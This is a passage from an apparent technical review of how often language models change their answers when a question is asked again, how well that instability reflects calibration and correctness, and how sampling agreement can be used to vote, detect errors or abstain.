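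Three of the tested models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, then picked out the sentences in each reply that addressed the main points of the question. An entailment model scored how far those sentences supported each other in each of the 45 pairs of replies. Kim and colleagues counted the replies as consistent if the average score was above 0.5. By this measure, Llama 4 Scout was consistent on 97.4% of the requests, GPT-5.5 on 97.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 92.2% and Qwen 3 on 89.6%.

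Despite these high figures, replies could still contradict each other fairly often. Suppose seven replies give one answer and three give the opposite, with agreeing pairs scoring 1 and conflicting pairs 0. The average would be 0.53, so the request would count as consistent, although two replies chosen at random would conflict 47% of the time. The score can also be too strict, because a detail that appears in only some replies lowers it even when nothing conflicts. One of Kim and colleagues' examples is a real conflict. Asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude Opus 4.7 said in one reply that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and domain validation, and in another that it guarantees only encryption.

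Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested how consistently the newest models answer repeated prompts, but on a different kind of task. The models received public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether they met a stated requirement, choosing "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". In October 2026, Suzuki sent each of 70 such prompts five times a day for two days, requesting temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it.

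On the first day, GPT-6 Astra changed its label on 6 of the 70 prompts through OpenAI's API and on 10 through Microsoft's Azure. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 11 through Anthropic's API, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on none. Suzuki also calculated the disagreement rate directly, which was 4.6% for Astra through OpenAI, 7.7% for Astra through Azure, 8.1% for Opus 5.5 and zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With only 70 prompts, a count of zero is still compatible with a true rate of change of up to 4.2% of prompts.

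Astra and Opus 5.5 did not accept a temperature of zero and ran at their default settings, while Google's service ignores the temperature field, according to its documentation. The results therefore show what a user of each service would experience, but do not compare the models under equal conditions.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) also tested judgements about documents, in this case labels for legal documents. GPT-6 Astra gave the same label for 28 of 30 items across twelve repeated conditions. No repetition study of plain factual recall was found for Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their disagreement rates on questions such as the height of a mountain could be lower than Suzuki's figures, because a widely published fact leaves less room for judgement, but this is an inference.

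### Why the rates do not share a scale

To compare the rules, suppose a model gives one answer to a question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its disagreement rate is 18%. The last column of the table shows how often each study's rule would count that question as inconsistent.

| Study | Questions and runs | Temperature | Rule for consistency | Questions that failed | Chance that the 90–10 question fails |
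|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicek and colleagues | 719 × 10 | Not stated | All ten the same | 13.2% to 19.8% | 65% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | 500 × 20 | 0 | All 20 the same | 10.6% to 50.4% | 88% |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | MMLU-Redux × 10 | 0.3 to 1.0 | At least nine of ten the same | 1% to 89% for the six models above | 26% |
| Kim and colleagues | 270 × 10 | Default | Average entailment above 0.5 | 2.6% to 10.4% | About 1% |
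| Suzuki | 70 × 5 | 0 where accepted | All five labels the same | 0% to 26% | 41% |

The figure for Kim and colleagues again assumes that conflicting replies score 0 and agreeing replies score 1. So the same behaviour would fail about 1% of the time under the most lenient rule and 88% under the strictest. The "questions that failed" column does not show that GPT-5.5 is several times as stable as GPT-5 mini.

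The measured rate of instability depends just as much on which part of the answer is compared. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 16% of the prompts, cited different passages as evidence on 33%, and changed some of its wording on all of them.

Other studies use similarity scores, which do not convert into any of these rates. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times each, then used a language model to score how alike the replies were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash. Replies that contradict each other can still get high similarity scores, so 0.932 does not mean that 93% of GPT-5's replies agreed.

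*Ask Again* (2026) compares lists that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity produced, scoring each pair by how closely the items and their order match. Pairs of ChatGPT lists scored about 0.95 and pairs of Gemini lists about 0.69, although fewer than one pair in 1,000 had identical text. These lists have no single right answer, so a change may only mean that the model chose different suitable items.

### What makes answers change more often

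Temperature has a large effect on small models. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 79% of questions consistently at temperature 0.3 but only 50% at temperature 1.0, while the share for Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 98% to 94%. Raising the temperature matters most when several answers already have substantial probability, which was probably the case more often for the smaller model.

Smaller models are usually less stable than larger ones from the same family. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often two replies to an identical prompt agreed on a reasoning task about what is in front of or behind what. Replies agreed 93.7% of the time for GPT-5 and 75.1% for GPT-5-mini; 96.4% for GPT-4.1 and 83.6% for GPT-4.1-mini; and 78.0% and 64.8% for two sizes of Qwen3.5. The task did not test factual recall, but the multiple-choice results show the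 same pattern. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that larger models are more likely to have been trained on the benchmark questions, which could make them look more stable than they would be on new ones.

Model size is a poor predictor of how often answers change across different companies' models. Llama 4 Scout gave the most consistent security advice of the five models Kim and colleagues tested, but also the lowest-quality advice.

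Answers about rare facts are also less stable. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked seven models for the birth dates of 128 people and used views of each person's Wikipedia page as a measure of fame. The probability that two answers matched rose with fame (correlation 0.72). For GPT-4, tested in July 2023, this probability typically reached 80% only for people whose pages had at least about 100,000 views over five years. For an older model, GPT-3's text-davinci-003, the threshold was about a million views.

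Jacomy and Borra set the temperature at or near zero but worded the question in 32 slightly different ways, so they did not measure regeneration alone. Rewording alone can have a considerable effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions and found that the share of answers switching between right and wrong reached at least 23%. Regenerated answers are probably more stable for famous subjects too, because a date that appears often in the training data should receive more of the probability.

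Numerical answers may change more often than names, because nearby numbers are often plausible too, but no direct comparison was found. GPT-4's answers for the same person's birth date had an average standard deviation of 296 days, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's had an average of 544 days. Numerical answers can also be very stable. GPT-4o's answers about Mount Bartle Frere had a disagreement rate of only 2.4%.

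When Suzuki repeated the test on eight deployments (each one model reached through one provider) with reasoning at its lowest setting, the number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, it rose from 14 to 42 of the 70 through OpenAI's API. Reasoning adds more random draws, but it may also lead different runs to the same conclusion.

Instability can also depend on the provider and the day. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages on 11 prompts through Anthropic's API but on only one through Amazon's service, with the same version and settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but its labels differed between the first and second days on one or two prompts, depending on the route, a change that five repetitions in one afternoon would have missed.

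The questions with unstable answers also differ between models. In the legal test, only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, and the correlations between the models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. A list of one model's unstable questions would therefore be of little use for predicting where another model will change its answer.

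## When instability reflects what a model does not know

A disagreement rate measures how often answers change. Treating it as a measure of what the model does not know takes a further argument, which has three premises:

1. Regenerated answers reveal how the model divides its probability among the possible answers.
2. The probability of an answer matches its chance of being right.
3. When the probability is spread over several answers, the cause is missing knowledge.

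Each premise can fail on its own. A low temperature can hide a nearly even split between two answers. A chat model can give the same doubtful answer almost every time. And a request to name a continent has seven right answers, so the replies may vary even if the model knows them all.

### Whether samples reveal the model's probabilities

At temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p limit, the decoder draws each token according to its probability, so the share of replies with a given meaning approaches that meaning's total probability as the number of samples grows. In a finite sample, sampling error makes the agreement rate too high on average. If a model divides its probability evenly between two answers, one of them will usually lead by chance. The average agreement rate is then 62% with ten samples, 56% with 50 and 54% with 100, although the true value is 50%. A tester who compared these figures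 with accuracy could conclude that the model was overconfident even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how many samples such comparisons need. The reference was 200 samples per question, with 1,000 trials at each smaller number. Results were compared using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The score was stable at 100 samples in every case, and often at fewer.

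At other temperatures, the samples come from a different distribution, and a low temperature exaggerates the lead of the most likely answer. The prompt also affects the distribution, as the irrelevant bank balance did in the mountain example. The premise holds only for one model, one prompt and one group of settings, so a tester who changes any of them has to sample again.

### What calibration means for answers in free text

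A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case, because each option is a single token whose probability researchers can read directly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that large models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options. Its authors did not expect good calibration without the list, because the probability of an answer would then be split among the many ways of writing it.

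In the Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) deal with this with a collapsing function, which assigns every possible reply to a class of replies with the same meaning. As with semantic entropy, the probability of a class is the sum of its replies' probabilities.

Semantic confidence is the probability of the leading class, which the agreement rate estimates. Semantic accuracy is 1 if the leading class matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A model is semantically calibrated if the two agree on average at every level of confidence. For example, when its leading answers have a probability of 70%, they are right on 70% of the questions.

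Calibration is a property of a set of questions, and it does not carry over to each question in the set. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on each of 100 questions, and is right on all 50 about geography but only 20 of the 50 about history. It is calibrated on the whole set, but when 70% of its answers to a history question agree, the leading answer has only a 40% chance of being right.

Researchers usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They sort the questions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more questions:

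ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of questions in bin m and N is the total. If half the questions have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 0.10. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version whose values are on much the same scale.

### Why predicting text could produce calibrated answers

Training a base model lowers its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. This loss has no explicit term for confidence in answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that semantic calibration arises as a by-product, because a miscalibrated model predicts text less well than it easily could.

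Take a group of questions on which the leading answer has a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. An adjustment could multiply the probability of every reply that gives the leading answer by 6/7, and that of every other reply by 4/3. The leading answer would then have 60%, the rest 40%, and the average loss would change by:

0.6 × ln(7/6) − 0.4 × ln(4/3) = −0.023 nats

The adjustment lowers the loss, so the model predicts text better. It does not change which answer is most probable, so that answer is correct exactly as often as before. Miscalibration therefore makes a model worse at predicting text, which is what its training measures, but does not necessarily make its answers less accurate.

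Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general form of this result that holds for any way of grouping replies into classes. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based on the model's confidence in its leading answer, would lower the loss.

Applying the theorem to real models requires two further steps, and neither has a complete proof. One is the assumption that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible because language model developers monitor the loss on text outside the training set and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point to get more labels right, which may explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

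The other step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make an answer less likely it must change the probabilities from the first token onwards. Imagine a question about where a treaty was signed, with "Paris" as the leading answer at 70%. For each possible first token, let g be the chance that a reply starting with it will end up giving Paris. The adjustment then multiplies the token's probability by:

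(6/7) × g + (4/3) × (1 − g)

The token "Paris" makes Paris practically certain to be the final answer, so the token's probability is multiplied by 0.86. "Vienna" practically rules Paris out, so its probability is multiplied by 1.33. "The" could begin a sentence with either answer and leaves the chance of Paris at 70%, so its probability stays the same. To apply the formula, the model has to be able to predict from the question alone how likely it is to end on each answer, but not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from such predictions, but this does not show that training would produce the circuit.

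The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained on rewards or preferences need not be, since their training no longer minimises cross-entropy loss. Reasoning before the answer should also disrupt calibration because, according to Nakkiran and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract, a model cannot predict its final answer before it has finished writing.

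### Tests on open models

Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 tests, on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. OpenAI designed SimpleQA to be hard for its own models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, while OpenMathInstruct-2 is harder and drawn mostly from competition-level problems.

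Each prompt included five examples in one of three answer styles: a single word or phrase, a complete sentence, or reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 replies to each one at temperature 1. For the factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model grouped the answers by meaning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Small base models answer fewer questions correctly than large ones, but their answers vary correspondingly more, as the second premise requires. The result for sentences is especially useful because the examples deliberately varied in structure, so the same answer could appear in many wordings. The models were still well calibrated after grouping removed these differences in wording.

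The chat versions were much less reliable. Many were miscalibrated, typically because they repeated their answers more often than their accuracy justified. The figures for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the calibration error could be:

| Model size | Base, one word | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Chat, one word | Chat, sentence | Chat, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
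| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if the replies were almost unanimous and almost always wrong. Accuracy of 5% or less is surprising for chat models of this size, so part of the error may come from how the software handled their one-word replies. The figures also come from difficult mathematics problems and should not be applied to questions of fact.

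Reasoning before answering made the base versions of Qwen3 less calibrated, but the chat versions were best calibrated when they reasoned first. Across all the families, base models that reasoned first were underconfident on both mathematics sets, while chat models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

Underconfidence here means that the leading answer was right at a higher rate than its share of the replies. On GSM8K the leading answer was right almost every time, although many individual attempts gave a different one. If the leading answer has 70% of the replies and is right, a tester who takes a majority vote gets the right answer, but a user who reads a single reply has a 30% chance of getting a wrong one.

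Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a small add-on for each to reproduce the model's own spread of final GSM8K answers from the question alone. When the add-on did this well, the original model's calibration error was small. The add-on did worst on replies that reasoned first and on the smallest model's full-sentence replies, where calibration errors were also large. These results fit the theory, but they cover only 15 combinations of model and response style on one mathematics dataset.

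Nakkiran and colleagues used reasoning-first answers only for mathematics, so their data do not show how reasoning first would affect answers to factual questions. It may matter less for a question such as the height of a mountain, where there is little to work out.

### What post-training does to calibration

Chat models go through several kinds of post-training, and the theory does not apply to all of them in the same way. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example replies with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so calibration could persist. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of replies that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

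Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives them in those proportions is calibrated, and is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gave the first answer, it would be right 60% of the time and earn more reward. Its disagreement rate would fall from 48% to zero, though it would know nothing more about the question. Training may not go this far, but any shift this way makes a chat model's stability a weaker sign that it knows the answer.

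Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and another that had DPO on top of that. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast for a different measure of confidence. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas DPO and a form of reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in decision-making tasks, reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning but left models highly overconfident.

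DPO may distort a model's confidence in both directions. *CATTO* (2026) notes that preference training constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of two replies, so the probabilities themselves can drift. Its tests found overconfidence in wrong predictions and underconfidence in right ones. Drift of that kind would be worse for a measure of instability than uniform overconfidence, because it would also make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

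The evidence that supervised fine-tuning is harmless is less consistent. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo2 after each stage of post-training and found that every stage made calibration on TriviaQA worse. It measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a reply. This score depends on the model's certainty about wording as well as about the answer, so it can rise when a model only learns a fixed style of reply. That may explain the conflict with the Mistral result.

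Tan and colleagues also had each base model score the replies of its chat version. On TriviaQA, using these scores cut the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo2 7B. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the errors with these scores were still between 0.23 and 0.32. The base models' probabilities were therefore better calibrated than the chat models' own, but they were not accurate on every set.

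Some chat models are better calibrated than their base versions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared the base and chat versions of eight models on sorting users' requests by purpose. The chat version was worse calibrated in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from 0.173 in the base version to 0.066 in the chat version. This does not overturn the results on trivia, because the task is far from factual recall and the confidence measure was approximate. But a tester cannot assume whether a chat version will be better or worse calibrated than its base version on a new model and task.

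Post-training may also leave information about doubt inside the model that no longer affects its answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a pattern of internal activity linked to confidence in base models could be used to raise or lower the confidence that the chat versions stated, in all three model families tested. The chat models must have kept something compatible with the original signal, although the experiment measured stated confidence rather than variation between answers.

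A tester can sometimes correct overconfidence by changing the temperature. Suppose a chat model choosing between two answers gives one of them 90% of the time, but that answer is right on only 75% of such questions. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the 90% to 75%, provided that each answer is a single token. Lamb (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, found that choosing a suitable temperature improved semantic calibration on several question sets. The tester needs questions with known answers to find that temperature, which may not suit other subjects.

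### OpenAI's test of answer frequency

The best-known test of the second premise on commercial models comes from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped identical answers by exact matching, and checked whether the most frequent answer was right.

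For all four models, the more often an answer appeared across replies, the more likely it was to be correct. For o1-preview, accuracy roughly equalled frequency, so an answer that appeared in about 70 of 100 replies was right about 70% of the time. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

The o1-preview result is a useful counterexample because o1-preview is a chat model that reasons before answering. The result is consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which does not guarantee calibration in such models but does not rule it out. The test also shows that their results on mathematics are a poor guide to how a reasoning model will behave on factual questions.

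Part of the larger models' advantage is arithmetic, because a model cannot be more than 100% confident and so its average overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini only 8.6%, so their average overconfidence could be at most about 62 and 91 percentage points. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration among the overconfident open models.

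The choice of questions could also make a model look overconfident. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model gives its leading answer a probability of 90% on each of 100 questions, that answer is right on 90 of them. If the four replies come from that model, at least one will be wrong on about 31 of those 90, and on practically all of the other ten. The set would keep about 41 questions, and the leading answer would be right on only 76% of them.

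Exact matching has the opposite effect. It lowers the measured frequency by counting two formats of the same date as different answers, and about a third of the answers in SimpleQA are dates. A model could appear well calibrated because the two distortions partly cancel, and the published results do not show how large either one was.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 100-sample test on later commercial models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The nearest equivalent is by Nakkiran and colleagues, who ran SimpleQA tests on open models and grouped answers by meaning.

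### When the question causes the variation

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would not show why the answers vary. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) report that when asked "Which country has the highest life expectancy?", ChatGPT sometimes answered Japan and sometimes Hong Kong. They count Hong Kong as correct for 2023.

The model may have been unsure of the figures, but the question is also ambiguous in two ways. Hong Kong is a special administrative region of China, so it belongs in a ranking of countries and territories but not in one of sovereign states. The question also gives no year, and the top-ranked place can change from year to year. Asking "Which country or territory had the highest life expectancy at birth in 2023?" would remove both ambiguities. If regenerated answers to that version still split between Japan and Hong Kong, missing knowledge would be a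 much more likely explanation.

Disagreement between answers does not indicate error when a question has several right answers. If a model named each of the seven continents equally often when asked to name one, its disagreement rate would be 86% and its accuracy 100%. Some questions have several right answers by accident. Wei and colleagues found that one SimpleQA question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition, but the car was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. Another asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying distance.

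The researchers had tried to exclude such questions. Writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season, so that later episodes could not change the answer. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped it if the answers differed. A third person's answers to a random 1,000 questions still revealed faults in 2.8% of them. Ordinary users do not check their questions this way, so faulty questions are probably more common in everyday use.

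Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, separate three causes of variation, which they call model uncertainty, prompt ambiguity and outcome variability. The last applies when no single value exists to be known, as with the time it takes to drive across Manhattan. They tried to tell the causes apart by the shape of the spread, drawing 25 answers from GPT-3.5 at a raised temperature for each of several questions:

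| Type of question | Example | Typical spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Cargo space of a fictional vehicle | Flat, with no favourite |
| Ambiguous question | Cargo space of a real SUV, without saying whether the rear seats are up or down | Two or more peaks |
| Variable outcome | Delivery time between two places | A rough bell shape around the expected time |
| None of these | Length of a well-documented vehicle | One sharp peak |

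These shapes can suggest why answers vary, but they cannot establish the cause in a particular case. In the mountain example, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct split its probability between two heights, which gives the distribution two peaks even though the question is clear and has one current answer. The split more likely reflects missing knowledge about which published height is up to date. Prabhudesai and colleagues also used only a few questions of each type and a model that is now old.

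Low agreement among regenerated answers is still a useful warning when a question is ambiguous, because it can correctly indicate that a reply may not match the answer the user wanted. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) reports that confidence scores based on repeated sampling tended to improve calibration more when questions were more ambiguous. Doubt about a question's meaning needs a different remedy from doubt about a fact, since a clearer question will not supply a fact that the model lacks.

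A model can also be calibrated to its training text without being calibrated to the truth. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues applies to questions that resemble the training data, where the text that follows a question usually answers it correctly. They expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most of the text on a subject repeats the same mistake, a model that predicts text well will repeat it, and its answers may not vary.

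When answers do vary, a tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. The tester first specifies the date, place, unit or definition that the question left open, and regenerates the answer many times. If the variation persists, the tester next adds a reliable document that contains the fact. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that more information reduces uncertainty due to missing knowledge but not uncertainty due to a variable outcome. The document should not state the answer in isolation, because a model may copy even an irrelevant figure from the prompt, as with the bank balance.

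## How well consistency predicts correctness

Even without knowing why a model's answers vary, a tester can check whether the unstable answers are wrong more often than the stable ones. This shows how well agreement ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct. Agreement can rank answers well without meeting the stricter standard of calibration, under which answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time.

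### Ranking, calibration and coverage

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, draws five samples for each and checks whether the modal answer is right. The figures in this example are invented:

| Samples that agree | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Four of five | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Three of five | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Answers with higher agreement are more often correct, so agreement is useful for ranking answers. It is poorly calibrated, however, because the agreement rate exceeds accuracy at every level, by 10 percentage points for unanimous answers and by 20 points where only three samples agree.

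AUROC measures how well agreement rates rank right answers above wrong ones. In the example, the tester pairs each of the 25 wrong answers with each of the 75 right ones, which makes 1,875 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher agreement rate, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average score. The right answer has the higher rate in 1,182 pairs and the two tie in 511, so the AUROC is (1,182 + 255.5) / 1,875, or 0.77. Random agreement rates would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

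AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing the agreement rates of 100%, 80% and 60% with confidence values of 90%, 65% and 40% would make the scores perfectly calibrated on these questions, but the AUROC would still be 0.77. A tester who has questions with known answers can therefore often correct poor calibration by relabelling the scores, but no relabelling can separate the six wrong unanimous answers from the 54 right ones.

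A system can also use agreement to decide when to abstain. Coverage is the share of questions that receive a definite answer. If the system in the example answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its accuracy is 75%. Requiring at least four matching samples lowers coverage to 80% and raises accuracy to 84%, and requiring all five gives 60% coverage and 90% accuracy. The strictest rule withholds 19 of the 25 wrong answers, but also 21 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

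### Voting on the final answer

Researchers first used agreement to improve answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 replies to each question, each with its own written reasoning, and kept the most common final answer. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

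The gains were smaller on two sets of factual questions that the model answered without documents. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.4% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine several facts.

One of their examples is the question of whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city called Albany. With greedy decoding, PaLM answered yes. In two sampled replies, it correctly answered no and named Albany, New York, although one of those replies supported the answer with slightly wrong population figures. Voting compares only the final answers, so it does not check the reasoning behind them.

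Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, the majority of five samples is right 68% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found that the agreement rate correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

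### Checking sentences and meanings

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the idea to longer texts. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and then generate 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. In the best-performing variant of their method, they asked ChatGPT whether each new version supported each sentence of the original passage. Sentences that few versions supported received high scores for probable error.

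Human annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found factual errors in 73% of them. The researchers measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that are flagged. Random flagging would score 73 out of 100, matching the percentage of sentences with errors. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 83.2 for the average token probability and 87.5 for the probability of the least likely token in each sentence.

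Using four samples instead of 20 only slightly lowered the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the human ratings, from 0.78 to 0.76. When ChatGPT compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with the model's own samples, the correlation rose to 0.86. A reliable source was better than the samples for ranking passages, though the two were about equal at detecting wrong sentences.

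Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on shorter answers in 2024. They ran each of six open models on 400 test questions from each of five question sets. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple mathematics problems. Some sets came with background passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes when given them.

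Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored whether answers shared a meaning. P(True), in which the model reads several of its own answers and estimates the probability that one of them is true, scored 0.698. A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity scored 0.687 and did worse on question sets unlike those in its training data.

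The result also varied little across model families and sizes, from 0.78 to 0.81. Farquhar and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors, because the tests also included wrong answers that a model repeats consistently, which the method is not designed to catch.

These three studies showed that agreement helps predict correctness. They all used models from 2024 or earlier, none of which had the long built-in reasoning of later systems.

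### A test on GPT-4o and Claude 4.5

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) published a more recent test, *When Models Hesitate*, at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They gave four models 130 prompts and sampled five responses to each at temperature 0.7. The prompts were 50 problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and 30 instructions with a format constraint, such as listing three colours in a particular data format.

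Their software reduced each reply to a number, a letter or a verdict on whether it met the constraint. They took the majority result as the model's answer and used the entropy of the five results to predict whether that answer was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, arithmetic | Accuracy, multiple choice | Accuracy, format constraints | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% | 67% | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.88) |
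| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 60% | 67% | 0.79 (0.71 to 0.87) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 64% | 67% | 0.75 (0.66 to 0.84) |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 76% | 100% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.77) |

The interval for GPT-4o nearly reaches 0.5, so its ranking may have been little better than chance. Arana and colleagues attribute this to the model's high accuracy, which left few errors to detect. The accuracy figures imply only 14 errors in 130 answers, which explains the wide interval. The small number of errors explains the low estimate less well, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 made only 19 errors and had the highest AUROC of the four models.

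The type of task probably matters more. Across the models, the AUROC was 0.66 on multiple choice, 0.68 on arithmetic and 0.96 on format constraints. GPT-4o made no format errors, so all its errors came from the two tasks where instability was a weaker signal. Over half of Sonnet's errors were format errors.

The figure of 0.96 also has little practical value. For format constraints, the extracted "answer" was whether the reply met the constraint, so the software had already identified the wrong replies. A tester with such software does not need to estimate errors from instability. The results of 0.66 and 0.68 are the relevant ones for tasks where the right answer is unknown, and they are well below the average that Farquhar and colleagues reported.

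Arana and colleagues also compare their measure with semantic entropy and find no significant difference. This was expected because they built the semantic entropy baseline with exact matching and describe the two measures as "functionally equivalent" on such tasks. The answers are numbers, letters or pass-or-fail results, which rarely need grouping by meaning. The study included no open-ended factual questions, where grouping matters more, so it does not show that testers can skip it.

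### Using instability to abstain or try again

Arana and colleagues pooled the results from 520 prompt-model pairs. All five samples agreed in 421 pairs, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of those (9.5%). In the other 99, the majority answer was wrong in 61 (61.6%). If the models had answered only when all five samples agreed, they would have answered 81.0% of the time with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 80.6% accuracy if they answered every time.

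The researchers report that this result stayed the same for any entropy threshold up to 0.5 and conclude that the threshold needs no careful tuning. The result stayed the same because they used five samples. With five samples, the lowest possible entropy above zero is 0.5004 nats, which occurs when one sample differs from the other four. Every threshold from 0 to 0.5 therefore allows an answer only when all five samples match.

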